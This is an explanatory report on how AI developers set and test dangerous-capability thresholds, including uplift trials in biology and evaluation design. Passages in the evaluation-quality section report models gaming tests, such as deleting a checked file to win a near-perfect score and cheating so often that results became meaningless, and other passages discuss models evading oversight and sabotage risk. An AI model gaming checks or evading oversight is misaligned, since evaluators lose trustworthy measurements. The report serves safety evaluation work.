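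OpenAI's cyber thresholds are the easiest of these to measure. A tester can set up a defended network and see whether the model breaks in, without volunteers or a laboratory. But experts still have to decide which targets are "reasonably hardened" and how many systems count as "many". The High threshold also doesn't specify an attacker, which weakens its link to a threat model. The governance framework fills that gap by referring to uplift for small organisations.

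*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the one for cyber. In the framework's main table, cyber is the only category in which High requires safeguards against misalignment, and those apply when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. If the cyber threshold is too high, OpenAI may therefore also be late in protecting itself from its own models.

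### How the baselines differ

A model's measured uplift depends on the baseline. Suppose novices complete a safe stand-in task 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 20% if they also have a chatbot from 2023, and 30% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points against the first baseline but only 10 against the second, so it would exceed a 15-point threshold only if measured against the first.

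OpenAI measures uplift in biology against a 2021 baseline, so any later improvement counts, whether or not it comes from AI. Google's baseline excludes only generative AI, so it rises when ordinary databases or laboratory tools get better. Anthropic applies its baseline only to novel weapons. It asks whether the team would still need the specialist if it had nothing better than the best AI models of 2023, so any help those models could already give doesn't count.

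Google's baseline is probably the easiest to reproduce in a trial, since researchers can ask the control group not to use generative AI. OpenAI's baseline would require the internet of 2021, which researchers can't give people. Today's internet contains years of newer material, some of it written by AI, so a control group using it will probably do better than one from 2021 would have. Such a trial would tend to understate uplift by OpenAI's definition, and a developer near the threshold should allow for that.

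### Thresholds for automated AI research

Thresholds for AI research differ from the others because developers can watch for the danger inside their own companies. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very capable assistant with the skills of a mid-career research engineer. Google has a level for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

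Google says it can use records of its own progress in AI research, as well as evaluations, because it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into that research than it does. Tests for misuse, it says, have to be conservative because outsiders might work much harder than the company to bring out a dangerous ability.

All three companies also have a threshold for faster AI progress, which applies regardless of the model's test results. Google's is the vaguest. A model reaches it if its use has accelerated AI progress "substantially" from historical rates, but Google does not specify how much acceleration is substantial or which years count as historical.

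Anthropic's threshold applies if the company observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at both twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, is a substantial cause of the doubling, and that the trend, if it continued, would bring even greater acceleration.

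In the policy's worked example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and their algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale-up is 3 × 3 = 9. Two normal years produce a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81. At double the rate of progress, developers achieve that 81-fold gain in one year. Because growth compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain.

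An earlier version of this threshold referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the rate of progress. If every researcher wrote code twice as fast but still had to wait for the same experiments to finish, progress would not double. The same evidence could therefore have met the threshold under one reading but not the other.

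OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a much larger acceleration. One way to reach it is for a model to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. That pace would have to last for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. The same step would take about ten weeks at Anthropic's doubled rate.

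The gap looks even larger with the figures from Anthropic's example. Five normal years of progress in one year would be a gain of 9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or about 59,000-fold, compared with 81-fold if the pace doubled. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts model generations and the two companies use different baselines. Still, progress could run at three or four times its old pace without meeting OpenAI's test.

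OpenAI's test also detects the danger late, and OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. After three months at five times the normal pace, a company has already made 15 months of progress. OpenAI therefore pairs the test with a leading indicator, the arrival of a superhuman research-scientist agent. This could trigger the threshold earlier, but it is much harder to tell whether such an agent has arrived. Anthropic counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration, which allows it to act sooner, although even people inside one company may disagree about what to expect.

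The required responses also differ. OpenAI promises to halt further development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. At its own threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, close monitoring of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments, and published reports with outside review. A company may reasonably set a higher threshold for a halt than for these measures, so a comparison of the two frameworks should consider the responses as well as the numbers.

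Anthropic's threshold seems the better one for an evaluator to copy because it gives a number and requires only a plausible link to automation. Proving the cause would be very difficult, since companies add staff and computing power at the same time as they adopt better models. The threshold's weak point is measuring overall AI capability, for which the policy gives the 9-fold example but no fixed method.

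### Lower written thresholds

If a framework contains only thresholds for severe harm, the developer has no formal reason to act on a smaller danger. Google addressed this in April 2026 by adding Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which cover significant harm that a model could cause before it reaches a Critical Capability Level.

There are two so far. The one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons applies to the same actors as the critical level, those with low to medium resources, but requires only a material risk of attacks that cause significant harm. The other concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its circumstances and gets around basic oversight so well that, without further protections, Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

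The wording of this second level puts the burden of proof on Google. A model can reach it because the evidence of safety is too weak, whereas most thresholds require evidence that a model can do something dangerous. This makes the threshold cautious, but it may also be hard to decide whether a model has reached it, since experts often disagree about when they can rule out a dangerous capability.

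When a model reaches a TCL, Google assesses the risk that remains with its protections in place. At a critical level, Google also requires a safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable) and recommends a specific level of security for the model's weights. At a TCL, it only has to judge that the security is adequate. A TCL differs from an alert threshold, which signals that a model may soon reach a critical level.

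OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is another lower threshold. OpenAI generally uses High for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, but for self-improvement it describes High as a sign that acceleration may be starting. The threshold's stated purpose is to prepare for Critical. OpenAI wants to have made significant progress by then on the safety research, operations and security that Critical will require. High itself requires only stronger security controls.

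This is a good use of a lower threshold, because Critical could follow quickly. It also has some practical importance now that OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, a model at this level, outside the company. But readers need to know which domain a High rating refers to, because in biology it means that a novice could create a known threat with the model's help, while in self-improvement it is mainly a deadline for preparations.

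Anthropic previously used a similar approach. In March 2025 it split its AI research threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatically accelerating progress. Version 3.4 now has a single threshold for automated research, though Anthropic notes that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that require less demanding protections.

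OpenAI also removed levels in 2025, reducing the four in its first framework to two, High and Critical. In response, thezvi argued that the whole point of a preparedness framework is to track and evaluate risks long before they become problems. The governance framework's lowest tier, Tier 1, partly restores what OpenAI removed. However, for both weapons and cyberattacks, it includes models that are little or no more useful than public information, so a model can be in Tier 1 without any cause for concern.

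### Whether to fix the tests in advance

Even when a threshold is well written, people can disagree about which test results show that a model has reached it. Gekker and colleagues want experts to settle these disagreements during design. Anthropic initially took a similar approach in its 2023 policy, which specified autonomy tasks and a 50% pass mark.

Anthropic soon had trouble following its own specifications. In an October 2024 review of the policy's first year, it disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks with ones it considered stronger, although on one reading it should have amended the policy first. In another area, it had not designed its evaluations to establish the safety buffer that the policy described, because nobody could confidently predict how much a model would improve with a sixfold increase in scale. It relied instead on observation and rough predictions.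 Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two AI research thresholds. But it acknowledged that, as models improved, confidently ruling out that they had crossed this threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would carry out sabotage.

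Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy took effect. Anthropic now says it can't specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it asks for a reasoned argument. For known weapons, for example, a developer should argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing the model's weights. Test scores can support the argument, but the policy doesn't set a decisive score.

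Anthropic made another major change in the same version by dropping its promise to keep risk at an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do. Its reason was that a careful company that paused alone might leave the lead to less careful ones. This is separate from the difficulty of specifying tests, which would remain even if every developer cooperated.

The main objection to argued cases is that they make it harder to hold a company to its commitments. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that the policy's first version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. With a commitment like that and a published pass mark, an outsider could compare the score with the mark and ask why the company hadn't paused. It is much harder to show that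 a company has broken a promise to argue well, and the company has a commercial interest in finding its own argument convincing.

Anthropic accepts part of this objection. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to judge whether each developer's argument is adequate. Anthropic also presented version 3.0 as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It now publishes regular risk reports and aims to have independent experts review them. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, has been able to request these reviews and approve the reviewers.

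OpenAI combines the two approaches. Under its governance framework, it sets performance levels in advance for tests it can run quickly and often. Some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. OpenAI then considers other evidence, such as expert opinion and more expensive outside tests, and makes an overall judgement.

OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed the threshold when the evidence was unclear. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened security and paused some work on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level. This approach makes a rough test much more useful, because the test only has to identify the models that are clearly below the threshold. The developer can take precautions with the rest while it investigates.

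Irregular and Anthropic disagree partly because they have different periods in mind. The authority in Irregular's example has one decision to make and looks one year ahead, so it can choose its tests shortly before it runs them. Anthropic's policy has to cover models that nobody has built yet, and a test named in it may be too easy by the time it matters. That is a reason to leave the tests out of the policy, but Anthropic could still write down, before each assessment, which results would lead it to conclude that a model had crossed the threshold. This would give outsiders something definite to check and prevent most of the late arguments that Gekker and colleagues worry about.

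### What the rules in California and Europe require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Developers choose the levels themselves and may use several tiers.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the main risks, signatories must define measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so they always have a next threshold to watch for. Requiring measurable tiers matches the first property that Gekker and colleagues recommend, though experts can still disagree about the result of a measurement.

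OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy both. Its second and third tiers for weapons and cyberattacks largely repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds, and its second tier for biology has the same wording as High. Yet the governance framework covers much smaller incidents. OpenAI could use the same wording in both frameworks because it defined the threshold by comparing what novices can do with what they could do in 2021, and that comparison doesn't depend on how many people an attack would kill. A threshold derived from an acceptable level of risk would probably have had to differ between the two frameworks.

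## Building evaluations at the threshold

Nobody can test a capability threshold exactly as written. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, describes a model that helps a novice create a known biological threat, and no responsible laboratory would let volunteers try that. Designers therefore have to find a safe task whose results help show whether a model meets the threshold, then choose a pass mark for it.

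The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of assessment. A bottleneck assessment tests one skill that attackers need and currently lack. A threat simulation assessment runs a large part of an attack scenario, with safe stand-ins for the harmful steps. Some assessments fall between the two, and the choice depends partly on how well experts understand the bottlenecks.

### Bottleneck assessments

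A bottleneck assessment starts from experts' judgement of what has stopped people from causing harm so far. Suppose they conclude that novices fail because they can't work out why an experiment went wrong. Designers then write tasks that test this skill, such as questions about failed virology experiments, and give them to trained virologists. They use the virologists' scores as a guide for setting a pass mark, then test the model.

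Evaluators do the same in other fields. The Forum's examples include tests of whether a model can help an attacker avoid detection and attribution, and research-engineering tasks on which evaluators score models against human experts' solutions.

Choosing the pass mark is one of the hardest steps, because it requires translating a test score into a judgement about real danger. The Forum calls human expert performance a natural reference point. If a novice using the model still does much worse than an expert, the bottleneck probably remains. This reasoning assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only near expert level. If a careful graduate student's skill would be enough for the attack, a pass mark at a senior virologist's level is too high. Designers can set the mark lower to leave a margin, or run a realistic trial to find out which test scores correspond to practical success.

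A low score can be good evidence of safety if the experts have identified the right bottleneck and the attacker can't get the skill elsewhere. That evidence can become outdated, because the model may pass the same test once somebody connects it to better tools.

A high score shows only that this particular skill may no longer hold attackers back. They might still lack materials, money or practice. When a model gets past every bottleneck that experts can identify, the developer can add safeguards as a precaution or move on to a threat simulation.

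### Threat simulation assessments

To simulate misuse, designers choose a substantial part of the scenario, replace anything dangerous with a harmless equivalent and run an uplift trial on it. They recruit people who resemble the attacker and randomly choose who gets the model. A grader who doesn't know who had the model judges the results.

Evaluators don't need volunteers if the worry is a model acting alone. They can put the model in an isolated software environment and see whether it finds unknown flaws and builds a complete attack without human guidance.

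The main advantage of a simulation is that designers do not have to guess which skill is the bottleneck. Participants will fail if they lack any necessary skill, even one the designers did not think of. A low result can therefore show that a model that does well on narrow tasks is ineffective in a realistic setting. The Frontier Model Forum nevertheless advises caution, because a negative result may come from a poor design or from too few participants to detect a real effect.

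A high result is the most direct evidence of danger available. Evaluators can use the measured uplift in a risk calculation like the one for the government that tolerates ten deaths a year, though the Forum reports no consensus on the method.

Even a good simulation differs from reality in ways that bias the result. Participants in a biology trial are given a working laboratory, the materials and a clear goal, all of which an attacker would have to arrange, so they will tend to succeed more often than an attacker would. But if a model could also have helped to obtain the materials, the trial does not measure that help and understates the uplift.

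### Qualities of a useful evaluation

Both kinds of assessment consist of individual tasks, and a badly built task can make the conclusion unreliable. Gekker and colleagues list the properties they want in an evaluation and cite a published example of failure for most of them.

They want tasks to be realistic, even when a task covers only a small part of an attack. Breaking into a test system is better evidence of capability than answering a question about how to do it. Irregular adds that many capture-the-flag challenges resemble riddles more than real attacks, so a good score is hard to connect to a particular risk. Google DeepMind ran its evaluations without internet access for safety, a precaution that is hard to fault given the break-ins of 2026. But evaluators who isolate a model should expect the score to understate what an attacker with internet access could achieve.

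The task should also be absent from the model's training data, or the model may succeed from memory. Gekker and colleagues describe a case in which a model had to extract a flag from a file. Without running anything, it wrote out a command and its output, including the flag, then submitted the flag and passed. The researchers who noticed this called it "soliloquizing". The score showed that the model had seen the puzzle before, but not whether it could solve a new one.

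Designers can write new tasks or disguise old ones. Gekker and colleagues suggest that a disguise is good enough if recognising the old task is harder than solving the disguised version, though they admit this is difficult to check. Designers can also change names and numbers at random on every run, which makes a memorised answer useless unless the model can work out the pattern behind the changes.

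A score means little unless the designer knows how difficult the task is in relation to the threshold. One set of hacking tasks uses first solve time, the time the first human team needed in the original competition, as its measure of difficulty. This worked well for that set. But in some cryptography challenges, a team finds the method quickly and then waits while a computer tries a huge number of possible keys. If the team finds the method in twenty minutes and the computer runs for eight hours, the challenge looks very hard even though it is quite easy. A model that solves it would appear far more capable than it is.

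Unintended shortcuts also make a task easier than its rating. Evaluators once scored a model on a debugging task by checking whether its output matched the contents of a certain file. The model deleted the file, output nothing and received a nearly perfect score. To prevent this, Gekker and colleagues want designers to map all the outputs that would pass, so they can be confident no easier route exists. Irregular also recommends thorough quality checks and a known solution.

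Such checks have become harder as models have become more resourceful. In July 2026 the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) relayed a warning from the evaluators at METR that none of their figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was a robust measurement of its capabilities. The model had cheated so often that its result depended on how evaluators counted the cheating. Counting every cheat as a failure may understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it never used. Finding a way around the rules is also a worrying capability in itself.

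Designers should state exactly which skill a task tests. Several groups have used challenges from CSAW, a long-running hacking competition, to measure models' cyber capabilities. Some of those challenges test general computer science, such as finding a path through a maze. A model could raise its average score by improving at these without becoming more dangerous.

Long tasks benefit from intermediate checkpoints. A model that carries out 90% of a process correctly and fails at the last step gets zero on a pass/fail score, the same as a model that never started. Checkpoints distinguish the two, and partial scores also help track progress between models. Checkpoints only help if they record the right thing, and a laboratory trial described below shows that this is easy to get wrong.

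Finally, the scoring has to fit the decision. The hacking tasks mentioned above can be scored in two ways. One gives credit only if the model completes the whole task unaided, which suits a decision about autonomous attacks. The other averages success over the steps, which suits a concern about human attackers, since someone who can do most of the attack may need the model's help with only one step.

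A badly chosen format can also reward the wrong thing. Blind guessing scores 25% on average on a multiple-choice test with four options, and Gekker and colleagues point out that a model gets the same credit whether it guessed the right answer, eliminated the wrong ones or understood the question.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, is one of the best-known bottleneck evaluations. It consists of difficult questions, in text and images, about practical problems in virology experiments. Each question comes with a set of statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies all the true ones, which makes guessing much less useful. A blind guess is right about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten.

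*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test's creators obtained the expert baseline by giving experts 15 to 30 minutes to answer a question they had not seen before. The experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Their average score was 22.2%.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with only the internet | 5.1% |
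| Virology experts, without AI | 22.2% |
| Novices with AI models from 2025 | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, alone | About 54% |

The figures for people come from Zhang and colleagues. The last figure comes from the *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that ran the tests in mid-2026. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so 54% is probably no longer the best result.

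A model can beat most virologists with a score below 54%. OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of them in early 2025, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a commentary by a researcher who helped run a large laboratory trial. Each virologist had answered questions in their own speciality.

The expert baseline of 22% is low in part because the questions are hard and the marking gives no credit for partly correct answers. Virologists with a failed experiment would also normally take more than half an hour and ask a colleague. The comparison therefore shows that models beat experts who work alone and quickly. The Frontier Model Forum recommends considering time, outside resources, incentives and relevant expertise when setting a baseline.

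With a pass mark at the experts' average, the test could rule out danger only until models passed that mark. It can still show that one model is better than another. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* lists it as an exception among public question sets on biological risk, most of which had become saturated. But a high score doesn't show whether a novice could use the model's knowledge in a laboratory, so researchers have to test that with people.

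### Trials with novices

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at SecureBio and the AI company Scale AI, tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, including the virology test. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, mostly did one long task each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. When working with AI, they could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

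After adjusting for variation between people and questions, the researchers estimated that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. They describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which divides the odds of a right answer with AI by the odds without it. Novices with AI were right about three and a half times as often as those without it. They also beat the expert baseline on three of the four task sets that had one.

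The exception among the eight task sets was a long virology design task, on which novices without AI scored 58% and novices with AI scored 53%, a statistically insignificant difference. The researchers had given everyone the paper that described the method, so participants already had much of the help a model could have offered. Some participants had also missed part of the instructions, which further weakens the result.

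The trial calls for some caution because only ten people produced the results on written questions, and participants knew whether they had AI. But the effect was large and appeared on seven of the eight task sets, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The laboratory trial that CSIS cites, the largest of its kind, produced a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Earlier trials of hands-on laboratory work had ten people or fewer, or were short.

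The work consisted of five tasks, done with harmless materials, that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and supplies to use. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had their safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

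The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) did, compared with five people without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that this comparison can't establish much. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

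Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures pointed to a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping cells alive over several generations, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was significant. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

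Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing the low success rates, so it is weaker evidence than the measures they had chosen in advance. It still makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely.

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people: biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30% without AI and 40% with it. If a designer had based this trial's pass mark on virologists' forecasts for unaided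 novices, the baseline would have been more than four times too high.

The survey also shows how a trial result might change a risk estimate. The forecasters initially gave a median probability of 0.3% to a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. They gave a median of 0.7% when asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. These are guesses about a rare event, but a developer could use the same method to agree on a pass mark before a trial begins.

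### Why novices gained less in the laboratory

The results are compatible because a model can exceed an expert's knowledge while a novice using it still fails at laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that discusses both trials, concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits CSIS's emphasis on hands-on technique.

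But the models' mistakes also account for some of the failures. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the central tasks. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly. Only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the lab work.

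Many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. When the researchers checked what people used in their last attempt, only 29 had a combination and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The checkpoint needed to record whether participants knew which materials to use, rather than whether the right ones were on their lists.

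This matters for anyone who reads the trial as evidence about current models, because a better model improves the advice people get but not their hands-on skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle poorly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. The 41% is an upper estimate, since some people who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the bench anyway.

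Novices also struggled to use the models well. In the computer-based trial, models working alone often outscored the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. A novice may not know what to ask, or may reject a correct answer. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their experiment. However, Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI more or uploaded more images did better at cell culture, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

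A model beating experts on questions is a reason to investigate further, but it is weak evidence that a novice can carry out the work. The disappointing laboratory result comes from untrained people using models from mid-2025, so it can't rule out danger from a model released in late 2026.

A trial with novices also doesn't measure the threat from experts. *LLMs didn’t help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift to experts matters more and will come first. An expert can spot a wrong answer, so the model's score on difficult questions may be a better guide to that threat. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, instead argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so even novices' inexperience offers little protection. The relatively high success in cell culture gives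 this argument some support, since Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be hard without a mentor.

More trials would help settle this, but they are slow and expensive. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR's commentary therefore proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check what the results of question-based tests mean, while developers keep running those tests on every model. Trials with experts would be harder still, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

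### Elicitation

A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators have tried hard to raise it. In a trial with people, the participants elicit the model's capabilities, well or badly, but evaluators who test a model directly have to do this themselves.

Evaluators usually begin by removing refusals. SecureBio, for example, tests "railfree" versions of models, which have no trained tendency to refuse and whose external filters the developer has switched off.

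Refusals can substantially lower a model's score. In another assessment, SecureBio reported that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in two biology tests. Suppose a model refuses 60% of the questions and answers half of the others correctly. Its raw score is 20%, but its score on the questions it answered is 50%. SecureBio therefore also gives results corrected for refusals. This correction is approximate because the model may refuse the hardest or easiest questions. Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse gives better evidence.

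Besides adding training and tools, evaluators can let the model reason for longer. The Frontier Model Forum recommends working with the teams that trained the model, who are likely to know how to get its best performance. Evaluators should then read the failures and sort them. They should fix easy problems, such as a badly worded prompt or a broken tool, and run the test again. A particular attacker might get around other weaknesses in some situations. Only a weakness that persists through all reasonable efforts is a real barrier to harm.

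Allowing several attempts at the same task also often raises the score, as in the example of the insider with ten tries. If independent attempts each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 2% of the time therefore has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

Evaluators should base the number of attempts they allow on the threat model and report it with the score. Someone looking for a software flaw on their own computer can try as often as they like and will see when an attempt works, but each attempt in a laboratory may take a week.

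### How much elicitation is enough

The Frontier Model Forum proposes that evaluators match the effort that relevant attackers could realistically make, given their resources and alternatives. Evaluators should assume that a sophisticated group can remove a model's refusals and build its own tools. They might assume that a novice has only common jailbreaks and software that anyone can download. If a new model is only slightly better than the last one, they can use earlier results to estimate the gain from elicitation, but a larger improvement calls for new experiments.

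This seems right in principle, because testing with unlimited effort would measure a danger that no real attacker poses. But evaluators can easily underestimate attackers. METR's commentary notes that a developer may have only days or a few weeks between the end of training and release. People outside have months, and they share what they learn. Once a skilled programmer publishes a tool that makes a model much better at biology, a novice can use it without understanding how it works. An estimate of what a novice could achieve therefore has to account for what others might build for novices.

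For this reason, the Forum suggests leaving a margin for techniques that people discover after release, or treating a result as valid only for a limited time. Phuong reported an improvement of about 30% from a few weeks' work at Google DeepMind. If the pass mark is 50% and a model scores 40%, a 30% improvement would raise its score to 52% without any new training. A developer who expects such gains should treat any score above about 38% as a possible pass.

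Nobody knows in advance how large the gains will be, so any fixed margin is partly a guess. Retesting the model later reduces the dependence on that guess, provided the developer can still act on the result. METR's commentary similarly argues that slow trials are tolerable when a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do this, so its margin has to cover every technique people will discover while the model remains useful to an attacker.

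## Testing below the threshold to follow progress

Even when every model fails the tests at the threshold, easier tests can help a developer estimate how far models are from the threshold and how soon one may reach it.

### Tasks graded by difficulty

In a 2024 protocol for testing autonomous models, METR sorted its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Each level's tasks take about four times as long as the previous level's. The percentages below are success rates for two imaginary models that METR used to explain its scoring.

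| Time a person needs | Example of a task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | Quick coding or research question | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | Small debugging problem | 94% | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | Fixing a Linux server | 80% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | Working out what a hidden function does | 50% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | Replicating a machine-learning paper | 10% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | Finding duplicate payments across currencies and time zones | 0% | 30% |
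| 64–256 hours | Turning a vulnerable network into a botnet | 0% | 20% |

To get a single score, METR adds up the success rates and converts the total, L, into hours:

H = 4^L / 60

Model A's rates add up to about 3.3, which gives 1.7 hours. Model B's add up to 3.7, which gives 2.8 hours. Every level has the same weight, so adding more easy tasks doesn't inflate the score. METR wanted an evenly spaced scale that developers could use to forecast progress and express a safety buffer.

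The two final scores look similar, but Model B completes a fifth of the month-long tasks and Model A completes none. An attacker who can try repeatedly would get far more from Model B. A developer who reports a combined score should therefore also publish the completion rate for each level.

METR suggested, as a very cautious limit, that a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if its developer then scaled it up fourfold. It did not propose a more general mapping from scores to danger.

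The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy used a single intermediate level. If a model could not complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic considered this enough to show that it had reached neither of the company's thresholds for AI research. Once a model could complete them, the company would begin testing for the full threshold and aim to have stronger security in place or nearly ready. The test was clear and took few resources to run, but it could rule out danger only while models failed it. The best models now complete some tasks that take a person a week.

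### Milestones and the 2024 pilot

Designers can also get information from hard tasks by giving credit for parts of them. Google DeepMind's 2024 pilot used milestones to estimate how likely a model was to complete tasks it had never completed.

In the pilot, published as *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong and colleagues tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and self-reasoning (a model's ability to reason about itself and change its own set-up). They found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs. The models' abilities were most developed in persuasion and deception.

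The estimates mattered most for self-proliferation, where tasks included installing a language model on a new server. The researchers divided each task into milestones. When a model failed at one, they put it in the position it would have reached by succeeding and let it try the next. They could then multiply the success rates. If a model passes four milestones 50%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the time, its estimated chance of completing the whole task is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.4%. Ten ordinary runs would very probably all fail, so without the milestones this model would look the same as one with no chance of success.

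In another method, the model proposed several actions at each step and a human expert chose the best. The more often the model needed the expert's choice, the less likely it was to succeed alone. If an expert chooses among eight suggestions at each of five steps, a model choosing at random would make the same five choices about once in 33,000 (8^5) attempts.

Højmark and colleagues examined both methods later in 2024 and found that they tend to underestimate a model's true success rate, the expert method more severely. The milestone method assumes the model must follow the designer's route, although it may find another. The expert method in effect counts only the chosen suggestion as a success, although several might have worked. This bias can make a model look safer than it is, so a very low estimate from either method can't rule out a capability. The estimates may still show progress between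 models if the bias stays about the same.

Google has since replaced the pilot's suite with what it calls early warning evaluations, which test the specific threats and scenarios behind its capability levels. In Google's current framework, persuasion corresponds to the harmful manipulation level, self-reasoning is closest to the stealth and situational awareness level, and self-proliferation has no level of its own.

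### Comparison with earlier models

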